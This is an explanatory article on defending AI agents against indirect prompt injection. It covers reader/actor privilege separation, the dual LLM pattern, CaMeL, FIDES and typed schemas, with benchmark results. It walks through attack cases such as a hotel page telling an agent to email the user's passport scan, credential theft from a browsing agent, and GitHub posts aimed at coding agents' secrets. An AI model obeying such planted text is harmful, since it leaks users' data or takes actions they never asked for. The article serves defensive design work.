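# Separating the AI agent that reads web pages from the agent that acts

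## How a web page can give orders to an agent, and what separating reader from actor means

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it open web pages, fill in forms, send email or spend money. Most of its tasks begin with reading, and much of what it reads comes from strangers, including web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Security researchers showed in 2023 that a stranger can plant instructions in this material, which the model may then carry out. One family of defences divides the agent in two. A *reader* processes the outside material and has few permissions. An *actor* chooses the important actions and has the tools to perform them. It learns about the outside material through a *return value*, which is whatever the reader passes back. Designers who accept the division disagree about where to divide the agent and how much the return value may contain.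 Others think that a single well-trained agent can do without the division.

### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels online, book the cheapest one with a rating of at least 8, and email the confirmation. The agent has a browser, the user's payment card, an email account and a folder of travel documents. One of the hotel pages contains an instruction, hidden from human visitors, to send the user's passport scan to a stranger.

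A human assistant would notice at once that this request came from a hotel and not from the employer. A language model has more difficulty because it has only one input. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of each page into a single text, which the model continues. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this training can fail where a rule in ordinary code would hold. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that put trusted instructions and third-party data into one context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. A database, by contrast, can accept a command separately from its values, so that a value such as a customer's name will not run as a command.

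Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the name *indirect prompt injection* for attacks on this weakness. Until then, people had mostly assumed the attacker would be the user, typing a crafted prompt into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with no access to the system could place text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion tools. From here on, *untrusted content* means any text or image the agent reads that someone other than the user or developer may have written. This includes a guest's review or a colleague's email, even if its author is honest. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them.

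Browsing agents face this problem at every step. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, describe the usual loop, in which the agent observes a page, reasons about the next step, acts, and receives the resulting page. Browser Use, a popular open-source agent they examined, perceives, reasons and plans in a single pass, so the model call that reads the hotel's text also picks the next action. They found that untrusted web content could hijack that agent and extract the user's credentials, and they built a working exploit. Developers have kept hardening their products since, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

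### What people have planted so far

The best count of real cases on the web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives a higher figure, 13 per million, but its total includes injections from two other search services, so it overstates the rate in the crawl. In four out of five cases in the archive, the site's own operator had put the injection there.

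Few of these operators were after anyone's passport. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 injections from all their sources by aim, with some overlap between categories:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the model's output | 8,894 |
| Forbidding reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
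| Improving the standing of a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to trigger commands, some of them destructive. These and the 13 attempts at theft, which together make up roughly 1% of the corpus, aim at the sort of damage that security engineers usually have in mind. But attempts to make a product or a source look better outnumber attempts at theft by more than a hundred to one. Someone shopping for a hotel should care about these too, because a hotel has an obvious reason to try them.

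Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found a similar mix of pranks, search-engine promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few crude attempts at theft or vandalism. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no base count, so the figure shows little beyond an increase.

Models rarely followed the instructions planted in these pages. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different real injections, in four page formats. Commercial closed models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs, and small open models did so in 50 of 1,200. The small models complied most often, 8% of the time, on pages that software had reduced to plain text. In six runs overall, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it.

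These rates don't measure the risk to a working agent. The task was to write a summary, with no tools attached, and most of the planted texts were fixed strings not tailored to any particular system. Nakibly and Babo cite laboratory attacks on AI coding editors that succeeded up to 84% of the time. The web count is also a minimum, because it relies on known phrases and misses pages behind a login and pages that show one text to agents and another to crawlers. An average over a billion pages is also a poor guide to the pages an agent will visit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security firm Zscaler, in which attackers first pushed their sites up the search results. One site ran a payment scam and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

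Attackers seem to concentrate on agents that hold something valuable. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed changes on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, and found only 43 hidden attacks, about one in 3.3 million. But 24 of the 43 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal the secrets that agent held. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the set-up. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

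### Why harm takes a combination of powers

A model without tools that obeys a planted instruction can produce a bad answer, but it can't send the passport scan to an attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The hotel agent has all three through the travel folder, the hotel page and the email account. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, because the attacker needs the page to deliver the instruction, the folder to supply the scan, and the email account (or some substitute) to send it. Real demonstrations have fitted this pattern. Nakibly and Babo recall one in which an agent connected to GitHub read a malicious public post and leaked the contents of private repositories.

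Willison's list concerns theft, but an agent can also do damage by acting, for instance by paying for the wrong room. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the list to cover such actions. It says an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes something or communicates externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision, such as a person approving its actions, or another reliable check. The rule limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't prevent it all. An agent that reads hostile pages and makes reservations, but has no private data, follows the rule and can still reserve the wrong hotel.

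Booking a hotel needs all three properties, so the user must either approve the steps or split the agent into a reader and an actor. The reader opens the web pages and has only one of the properties, exposure to untrusted input. The actor has the other two because it can use the card, the folder and the email account, and it stays within the rule as long as nothing untrustworthy reaches it. But the actor receives a return value that the reader made from the hotel's page. If that value can still carry the hotel's instruction, the actor has all three properties.

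### An older idea from operating systems

Computer security had a principle for this long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called it *least privilege* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, turned the principle into a design called *privilege separation*, for programs that need high privileges and must also handle untrusted data. Their case was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. An OpenSSH server needs high privileges to let people in, but it also has to interpret data from anyone on the internet who connects, and a single bug in the interpreting code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.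 They split the server into two processes. An unprivileged process communicates with the network. A small privileged process, the monitor, only handles a short fixed list of requests, such as checking a password, and rejects any that don't belong to the current stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gains almost no privileges and can only get the monitor to perform actions on the list.

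The reader corresponds to the exposed process and the actor to the monitor. The analogy holds well for the reader. The operating system restricts the exposed process no matter what code runs inside it, and the software around a reader can likewise withhold the email tool even if an injection fully controls the model. Asking the reader in its prompt not to send email would not provide the same protection. The analogy is weaker for the actor. The monitor is ordinary code that rejects anything outside its list, but an actor is a language model, and a stray sentence in the return value may manipulate it just as it manipulated the reader. What the return value can contain therefore matters much more when separating agents than when separating processes.

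### A separate context is not a smaller set of powers

Developers often split agents for reasons unrelated to security. The amount of text a model can take in at once, its *context window*, is limited, and long pages fill it quickly. So a main agent may start a sub-agent with a fresh window, let it read forty pages, and receive a paragraph in return. Splitting can also save computation. As far as Mudryi and colleagues could tell from papers and demonstrations, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use relied on smaller, specialised models to perceive pages.

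On a diagram, such a system looks just like a reader and an actor. But suppose the sub-agent that reads the hotel pages has its own context window and also the main agent's tools. It follows the planted instruction, opens the travel folder and sends the passport scan itself, even though the main agent never sees the page. A security boundary has to isolate permissions, not just context, so that the model exposed to the page cannot reach the folder or the email account.

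Without those tools, the sub-agent cannot email the scan itself, but it can still write a paragraph telling the main agent that the hotel requires guests to forward their passport to a certain address. The attacker now has to go through the sub-agent's return value, so the strength of the boundary depends on how tightly the designer controls what the sub-agent can return.

### Control flow and data flow

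The influence of a page on an agent comes in two forms, and the hotel errand shows both. Written out as a plan, it has five steps:

1. Open the three hotel pages.
2. Take a price and a rating from each.
3. Drop any hotel with a rating below 8.
4. Book the cheapest hotel that remains.
5. Email the confirmation to the user.

*Control flow* is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. In this example, it consists of the five steps and the test in step 3. *Data flow* is which values reach those actions and conditions, such as the prices, the ratings, the name of the hotel in the booking and the recipient of the email. Suppose Hotel A costs €140 and has a rating of 8.4, Hotel B costs €155 with 9.1, and Hotel C, whose page carries the planted instruction, costs €120 with 7.6. The agent should book Hotel A. If it obeys the instruction about the passport, it performs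 a sixth action that the user never requested, and the page has changed the control flow. If Hotel C's page instead claims a rating of 8.2, it changes only a value, and the agent runs the same five steps in the same order but books Hotel C.

If a designer fixes the five steps before the agent opens any page, no page can add a sixth. The ratings must still affect the result, because the user asked for a choice that depends on them. Every design has to let page content influence the outcome, and the main views differ over how much.

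The strictest view, which goes back to Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of a privileged and a quarantined model, is that the acting model should never read outside text. A less strict view lets the reader return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, under a *schema* that defines the fields of a return value and what each may contain. Others would let the reader write a prose summary, which preserves far more of the page but also gives an attacker far more opportunity to pass instructions to the acting model. A fourth view is that one agent can both read and act if its developers train it to resist injections and restrict its environment. A final view, from work on browsers, separates sites from one another and parts of a page from one another, so that a guest's review and the booking form on the same hotel page can be given different levels of trust.

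## The view that the acting model should never read outside text

The case for a strict boundary starts from the assumption that an attacker who gets text into a model's prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. Willison (2025) argues in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that designers should make this assumption. Training and filters lower the odds that a given injection works, but the attacker can keep trying new wordings. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

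If that is right, the safe course is to keep the attacker's words away from the actor altogether. The actor's context then contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Hotel C's page might include an instruction tuned for months against this exact model, but the actor never receives it and so can't follow it. The designer has to make sure that the surrounding software never lets outside text through, but doesn't have to test the actor against every new attack.

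The argument covers only commands. The model that reads the page still processes the injected text, and proponents of this view expect it to sometimes follow the instructions in that text. It may then return a false price or rating, which the acting agent will use.

### The dual LLM pattern

Willison (April 2023) turned the idea into a design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He called the actor the privileged LLM and the reader the quarantined LLM. The reader has no tools, because Willison assumed it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software called the controller runs the actor's tool calls and stores whatever comes back from outside under a name such as `$VAR1`. The stored value is an *opaque variable*, meaning that the actor can pass it to a tool by name but cannot read it.

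Willison's own example was summarising an email. The hotel errand takes a few more steps:

1. The controller gives the actor the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The actor asks for the three hotel pages. The controller fetches them, stores them as `$PAGE_A`, `$PAGE_B` and `$PAGE_C`, and tells the actor only that they are ready.
3. The actor asks the reader for the price and rating on each page, one page at a time. The controller inserts the page into the reader's prompt and stores the answers as `$PRICE_A`, `$RATING_A` and so on.
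4. The actor calls a small comparison function with the names of the six variables and the minimum rating of 8. The controller fills in the real numbers. The function drops Hotel C, which has 7.6, finds that €140 is less than €155, and stores Hotel A as `$CHOICE`.
5. The actor calls the booking tool with `$CHOICE`, and the controller stores the result as `$CONFIRMATION`.
6. The actor tells the email tool to send `$CONFIRMATION` to the user's address.

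The comparison function is an addition to Willison's example, but it is an ordinary tool. The actor has booked a room without learning which hotel it chose or what the room cost. The instruction about the passport scan reached only the reader, in step 3, and the reader could not follow it because it has access to neither the travel folder nor the email account.

Suppose the reader follows the attacker's instruction as far as it can and returns a sentence instead of a rating. The comparison function needs a number, so it fails. If the controller then quotes that sentence in an error report to the actor, the attacker's words reach the actor. Willison worried about mistakes of this kind. Each new feature gives developers another chance to leak outside text into the actor's context, and one leak is enough to expose the actor to an attacker's instructions.

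He listed other weaknesses and called the solution "pretty bad". The pattern treats everything the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the actor reads it. The reader's text can also appear on the user's screen, where it might trick the user into copying private data to a hostile site. He allowed one exception to the ban on reading. If the reader only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the actor.

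### Related patterns and what they leave exposed

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend six patterns for building agents, including the dual LLM, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison's post of the same name comments on their paper). Their guiding rule is that untrusted content an agent has taken in must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with today's kind of language model, so each pattern rules out some tasks.

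In *plan-then-execute*, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, then sticks to that list. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would plan to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can still change the body of the email, but it cannot add a third call or redirect the email, because the plan already fixes the calls and the address.

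*Map-reduce* gives each document its own reader, then combines the answers with either plain code or an actor that receives only checked values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Each reader checks whether one file is an invoice. A malicious file can be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect the verdict on any other file. Calling the reader once per page protects the hotel errand in the same way. If a single call read all three pages, text on Hotel C's page could raise both Hotel C's rating and Hotel A's price.

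The dual LLM pattern is more general than map-reduce, because the actor can request any piece of text and pass it on by name. Whoever wrote the page can still influence the text behind the name, even when that text is an email address that determines where a document is sent.

*Context minimisation* deals with injections in the user's own request, which the other patterns do not stop. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds a sentence designed to extract a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query and deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so the added sentence cannot influence the reply directly. But the message has already shaped the query, and the model reads whatever the database returns. If strangers can write to the database, the pattern does not protect the model from injections they put there.

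### CaMeL: a program with labelled values

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a gap in the dual LLM pattern. In their example, which Willison recounts, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The actor plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the reader has to extract the address from them, and an attacker who can put an injection in the notes can make the reader return a different address. The agent then follows the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

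The CaMeL system keeps the actor separate from the reader and also tracks each value through the task. Before any outside data arrives, the actor writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted content, it calls the reader like any other function and specifies the type of answer to return.

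The interpreter also attaches a *label* to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls their two parts *Sources* and *Readers*, respectively. "Readers" here means people, not the reader model. A value computed from other values inherits their origins. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The system can also refer a doubtful call to the user.

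For the hotel errand, the actor might write the program below. The comments show the labels that the interpreter would attach as it runs.

```
hotels = ["Hotel A", "Hotel B", "Hotel C"]    # from: user
offers = []
for name in hotels:
    page   = open_page(name)                  # from: this hotel's site
    price  = reader("price in euros", page)   # from: this hotel's site
    rating = reader("guest rating", page)     # from: this hotel's site
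    if rating >= 8:
        offers.add(name, price)
choice  = cheapest(offers)                    # from: user, hotels' sites
receipt = book(choice, user_card)             # from: all of these and the

#   booking service

# may be seen by: user
send_email(to=user_address, body=receipt)     # address from: user
```

The two calls that matter are `book` and `send_email`. A sensible policy for `send_email` requires that the address come from the user and that the recipient be allowed to see the body. Both conditions hold here, so the email is sent.

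A policy for `book` that required every argument to come from the user alone would block every booking, because `choice` depends, as the user intended, on information from the hotels' sites. A workable rule would allow any hotel on the user's original list, perhaps up to a maximum price, and ask the user about anything else. CaMeL's policies can express this rule, but somebody has to think of it and write it. Even with this rule in place, a false rating on Hotel C's page would win it the booking.

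Labels help most when the untrusted value is a destination. Suppose the user also asks the agent to send the passport scan to whatever address the hotel gives for check-in documents. Under the plain dual LLM pattern, the address would be stored in an opaque variable, and the agent would send the scan to whatever address was on the page. Under CaMeL, the address is labeled with the hotel's site as its source, and the scan is labeled as readable only by the user. CaMeL therefore applies its policy and either refuses the call or asks the user.

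*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted values may decide which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, as Hotel C's rating does at the `if` line, but they cannot add a branch. The program and the interpreter alone provide this protection, while the policies guard the values that pass through.

The arrangement can also protect privacy. Extracting a price is easier than planning a task, so the reader can be a small model on the user's own machine. The company that runs the actor then sees the request but none of the user's mail or files. However, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone must write the policies and keep them up to date. If approval requests are too frequent, users will start approving everything.

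### CaMeLoT: checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies at each call, which can be too late. If the final email in the hotel errand breaks a policy, CaMeL detects the violation only after the agent has charged the card. A check on a single call also cannot express a requirement about later actions, such as sending a confirmation after every booking.

Nikolaou and colleagues published CaMeLoT in September 2026 to deal with both problems. It takes the program that CaMeL's actor has written and converts it into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. It marks each point with the tool called there and with the arguments that come from untrusted sources. A model checker, which is software that tests a rule against every path through such a map, then looks for violations. The rule about confirmations would read

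AG(call_book ⇒ AF(call_send_email))

Here AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "sooner or later on every path from here". So if the program books a room, every path from there must eventually send an email. If the rule fails, the model checker produces a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT passes a description of that path to the actor, which rewrites the program, and the cycle repeats until the program passes or reaches the repair limit. This all happens before the agent opens a page or spends any money.

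Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules of this kind on an agent that handles alerts for a company's security team, using one deliberately unsafe program per rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had picked mostly rules that CaMeL can't enforce, so the result gives little indication of how often such violations occur in practice. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses in a standard benchmark. The others depend on facts that are available only while the program is running, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeLoT runs before CaMeL rather than replacing it. CaMeLoT also treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

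### FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity: planning during the task

A program written in advance can only handle events that the actor foresaw. The program above has no line for what to do if the booking service replies that Hotel A is full. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that chooses one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, and relies on labels to keep those choices safe.

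Each value in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and readable only by people who may read all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The actor's context also has a label, which starts as trusted.

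When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the context's label. It shows the actor any part that would leave the context's label unchanged and puts the rest into opaque variables. If the developer has labelled a booking service as trusted, the actor would see the service's reply and could move on to Hotel B, but it would not see the text of a hotel page. Willison's controller, by contrast, hides the result of every tool call that might contain outside text.

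The actor can ask an isolated reader about a hidden value and receive the answer as another variable. It can also open a variable and read it, but its context then becomes untrusted, which limits what it may do from then on. FIDES applies two main policies. A consequential action, such as a booking, requires a trusted context. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read what it contains. An actor that opens Hotel C's page can therefore still report on it to the user, but can no longer make a booking. FIDES breaks the strict rule by letting the actor read outside text. Its basic form still serves the rule's purpose, because no model that has read such text freely can go on to take a consequential action. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy that lets the actor see a yes-or-no answer from the reader and still act.

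The confidentiality labels stop the agent from copying secret data into a channel that outsiders can see, but an outsider could still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. A rule strict enough to prevent that would forbid most useful work on private data.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, leave more of these decisions to the user. Their system also has an actor and a reader, each with its own access token, the credential that online services check before they grant a request. The actor's token gives access to everything the user can reach, while the reader's gives access to nothing by default. The actor refers to untrusted content by identifiers such as `#DATA0`, which work as opaque variables.

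The system alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter the final answer or an action that the reader could not have taken itself. It also does so when the actor is about to follow untrusted text as instructions, as it must if the user asks it to find an installation guide online and carry it out. The alert shows the data, where it came from and where it would go. In the hotel errand, the user would see the name of the chosen hotel before the booking went through and could notice that it was the wrong one. The alerts protect users only if they read them. Users can mark a source as trusted once, always or never, which reduces later alerts.

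### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. It simulates four settings in which an agent works for a user: an office workspace with email and files, a bank, a travel service, and the messaging application Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and, in its first version, 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark plants each injection where a stranger's text would appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to determine, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts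 that achieve the attacker's goal.

In 2025, Costa and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They assumed that the attacker knew the agent's tools. In the table, utility is the average across the four settings without attacks, and the attack count is what remained after the researchers checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand.

| Agent | Policies enforced | Utility | Successful attacks |
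|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | no | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent | yes | 42% | 0 |
| Agent with every tool result hidden | no | 47% | 0 |
| FIDES | no | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | yes | 50% | 0 |

The agent with every tool result hidden tests the strict view most directly. No attack got through, even though it had no policies, filter or special training, but it completed little more than half as many tasks as the ordinary agent. FIDES with its policies recovered a small part of that loss. Without them, it let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the actor from opening a hidden value and continuing to act. FIDES fell furthest behind the unprotected agent in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of tasks require the actor to know what a message or file contains before it can choose the next step.

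The zeros need qualification because Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, which are the attacks that a hidden value can still carry. They also labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer with a real product has to guess where attackers will write, and a field wrongly marked as trusted goes straight into the actor's context.

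The utility figures are dated, because GPT-4o is from 2024. In the same study, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's utility on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Kim and colleagues' results come from the same generation of models. They tested GPT-4o on a version of AgentDojo that they had extended to include false information as well as commands. Attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks against an unprotected agent and on none against their system. But they counted an attack as defeated whenever the system raised an alert, because the user might refuse. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task, while an agent that asks the user before every tool call raised 4.1. It also used nearly twice as much text as the unprotected agent.

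Debenedetti and colleagues claimed in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. On 22 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT failed because the model had written a program that didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably fix many of these failures. On another 17, both systems blocked the program for breaking a policy. A better planner will help with those only if the task can be done in a way the policy allows.

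*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Across nine pairings of defence and model, attacks succeeded between 0 and 6.4% of the time, whereas one attack succeeded 50% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to groups of cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it, although the guarantee for a single agent does not automatically extend to a group.

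Some of the lost utility may come from how researchers measure it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that systems of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks, but they object to the comparison behind that figure. The protected agent fails a task as soon as a policy blocks a call, while the unprotected agent may do anything, even though real products without such protection ask a person to approve most consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of human approvals. By this measure, even a basic system of labels reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

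Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the actor about the labels and policies, so that the actor can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten chores, the user reads the email once and declares it safe, and the agent does all ten without asking again. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But once the user vouches for the email, its text enters the actor's context as trusted, so protection against anything hidden in it depends on how carefully the user read it.

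## The view that the reader may return numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

An opaque variable works well when the actor only has to pass a value along, but fails when the actor has to look at the value to decide what to do next. In the hotel errand, a comparison function could choose a hotel without showing the actor any prices, because the user had given an exact rule. If the user had asked for "the best value" instead, the actor would have had to weigh prices against ratings itself. The problem is worse for an agent that repairs software, which can't fix a bug when the system hides every fact about it.

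Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, propose letting some facts through. Their design, *type-directed privilege separation*, allows the reader to return four types of value that the actor can read:

- an integer
- a decimal number
- a *boolean*, meaning a yes-or-no answer
- an *enum*, meaning one choice from a list that the developer wrote beforehand

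A return value may combine several of these, but free text has to stay in opaque variables. Jacob and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot put a command into any of the four types. A command needs words, which numbers and yes-or-no answers don't contain. An enum contains words, but the developer chose all of them, so the attacker can only pick one.

Willison had already let the actor see a choice from a few fixed categories, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had allowed a reader's output to reach the actor if it met certain safety constraints. Jacob and colleagues turned this into a general rule about which constraints are enough, and tested it on three applications. The rule is meant for developers who are building one particular application and can work out in advance which facts it will need. CaMeL, by contrast, has to handle whatever a user asks, and sometimes stops to request approval.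 Jacob and colleagues suggest that CaMeL could use typed answers too. Its actor cannot currently learn why a program failed, but it could safely learn that the reason was number 3 on a list of known problems.

### A schema for the hotel errand

For the hotel pages, the developer's schema might look like this in simplified notation:

```
room_available:  true or false
price_euros:     whole number from 0 to 1000
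rating_tenths:   whole number from 0 to 100
missing:         "nothing", "price", "rating" or "both"
(no other fields)
```

The rating is in tenths, so 8.4 becomes 84. A decimal field would let the reader add any number of digits. The last field is for pages that show no price or no rating. Without it, the reader would have to fill in every number and would make up the missing ones.

From Hotel A's page, the reader should return true, 140, 84 and "nothing". The actor can read these values and reason about them. If Hotel A fills up before the booking goes through, the actor already has Hotel B's price (€155) and rating (9.1), so it can book Hotel B or ask the user.

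Software can force the reader to keep to the schema while it writes. A language model produces its answer in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each possible token a probability, and the software picks one. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that the schema doesn't permit at that point before the software picks. Once the answer reaches the `room_available` field, only "true" or "false" can follow. An injection that fully controls the reader can make "true" more likely than "false", but it can't produce a sentence there.

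Ordinary code should then check the finished answer before the actor sees it. Some constrained decoders enforce a field's type but not its range, so this code may have to reject an out-of-range rating such as 8,400. It should also build a new return value from the numbers instead of forwarding the reader's text, because an attacker could pass extra information through the choice between writing 84 and 84.0. If a check fails, the actor should learn only that it failed, because an error message that quoted the rejected answer would bring back the leak that Willison worried about.

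The list of choices behind an enum needs the same care, and it has to come from the developer or the user. Suppose the developer lets the reader pick a hotel by its position in a list of search results. The reader returns only a number, but if the software looks up that number and shows the actor the hotel's name, the actor reads text that a stranger wrote.

A schema is much less effective if the model that reads the page still has dangerous tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested defences on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. When the only defence was to put messages into JSON, a common format for structured data, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. When the only defence was to divide the tools between two agents, 0.31% worked, and none worked when both defences were used. However, a JSON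 field can hold a whole paragraph of free text, which Jacob and colleagues would not allow.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also advises developers to connect the parts of an agent through enums and fixed schemas, so that attackers have no free-form channel between those parts. It says structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but "don't fully remove" it.

### Three applications

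Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary version and a separated version of three agents, and attacked both versions of each.

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products copied from real listings. Jacob and colleagues gave it 500 shopping instructions, ran each five times, and counted an instruction as completed if the agent earned full marks in three of the five trials. WebShop has no customer reviews, so they generated some with GPT-4o and added an injection to one review of the product the user wanted. The injection was meant to discourage the agent from buying that product, as a rival seller might want to do.

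In the separated version, the reader takes one review at a time and returns two integers that score how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The actor works with the median of each score and the number of reviews. Attack success fell from 31.7% to zero, and utility rose from 21.8% to 22.4%, a difference of three instructions.

That zero is partly due to the median. If five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and it stays at 8 if an attacker turns one of the 8s into a 0. The types block any instructions in the hostile review, and the median limits the harm from its false score. An attacker who writes three of the five reviews can lower the median to 0, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they assume most reviews are honest.

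The utility result is weaker evidence than it looks. WebShop's instructions ask for certain attributes and a price, and they were written before reviews were added. An agent can therefore complete them without learning anything from a review, so the test can't measure how much a shopper would lose by getting two numbers instead of the review text.

The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Jacob and colleagues generated calendars for 200 people, each with 10 to 30 events in the week, and put the people into 100 pairs. In each pair, one person's agent had to agree on a meeting time with the other person. For the attack, the other person replied with an injection asking for the contents of the first person's calendar. Each event contained a secret code, and the attack succeeded if that code appeared in any email the agent sent.

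The separated version works in four steps:

1. The reader goes through the email thread, without access to the calendar, and returns a list of proposed times. Each is a choice from the one-hour slots of the week.
2. The reader puts the meeting's topic, video link and other details into an opaque variable.
3. The actor compares the proposed times with the calendar. It either enters the meeting, with the opaque description filled in, or proposes other times.
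4. If a reply is needed, another model writes it from the user's original request and the new times. It never sees the calendar.

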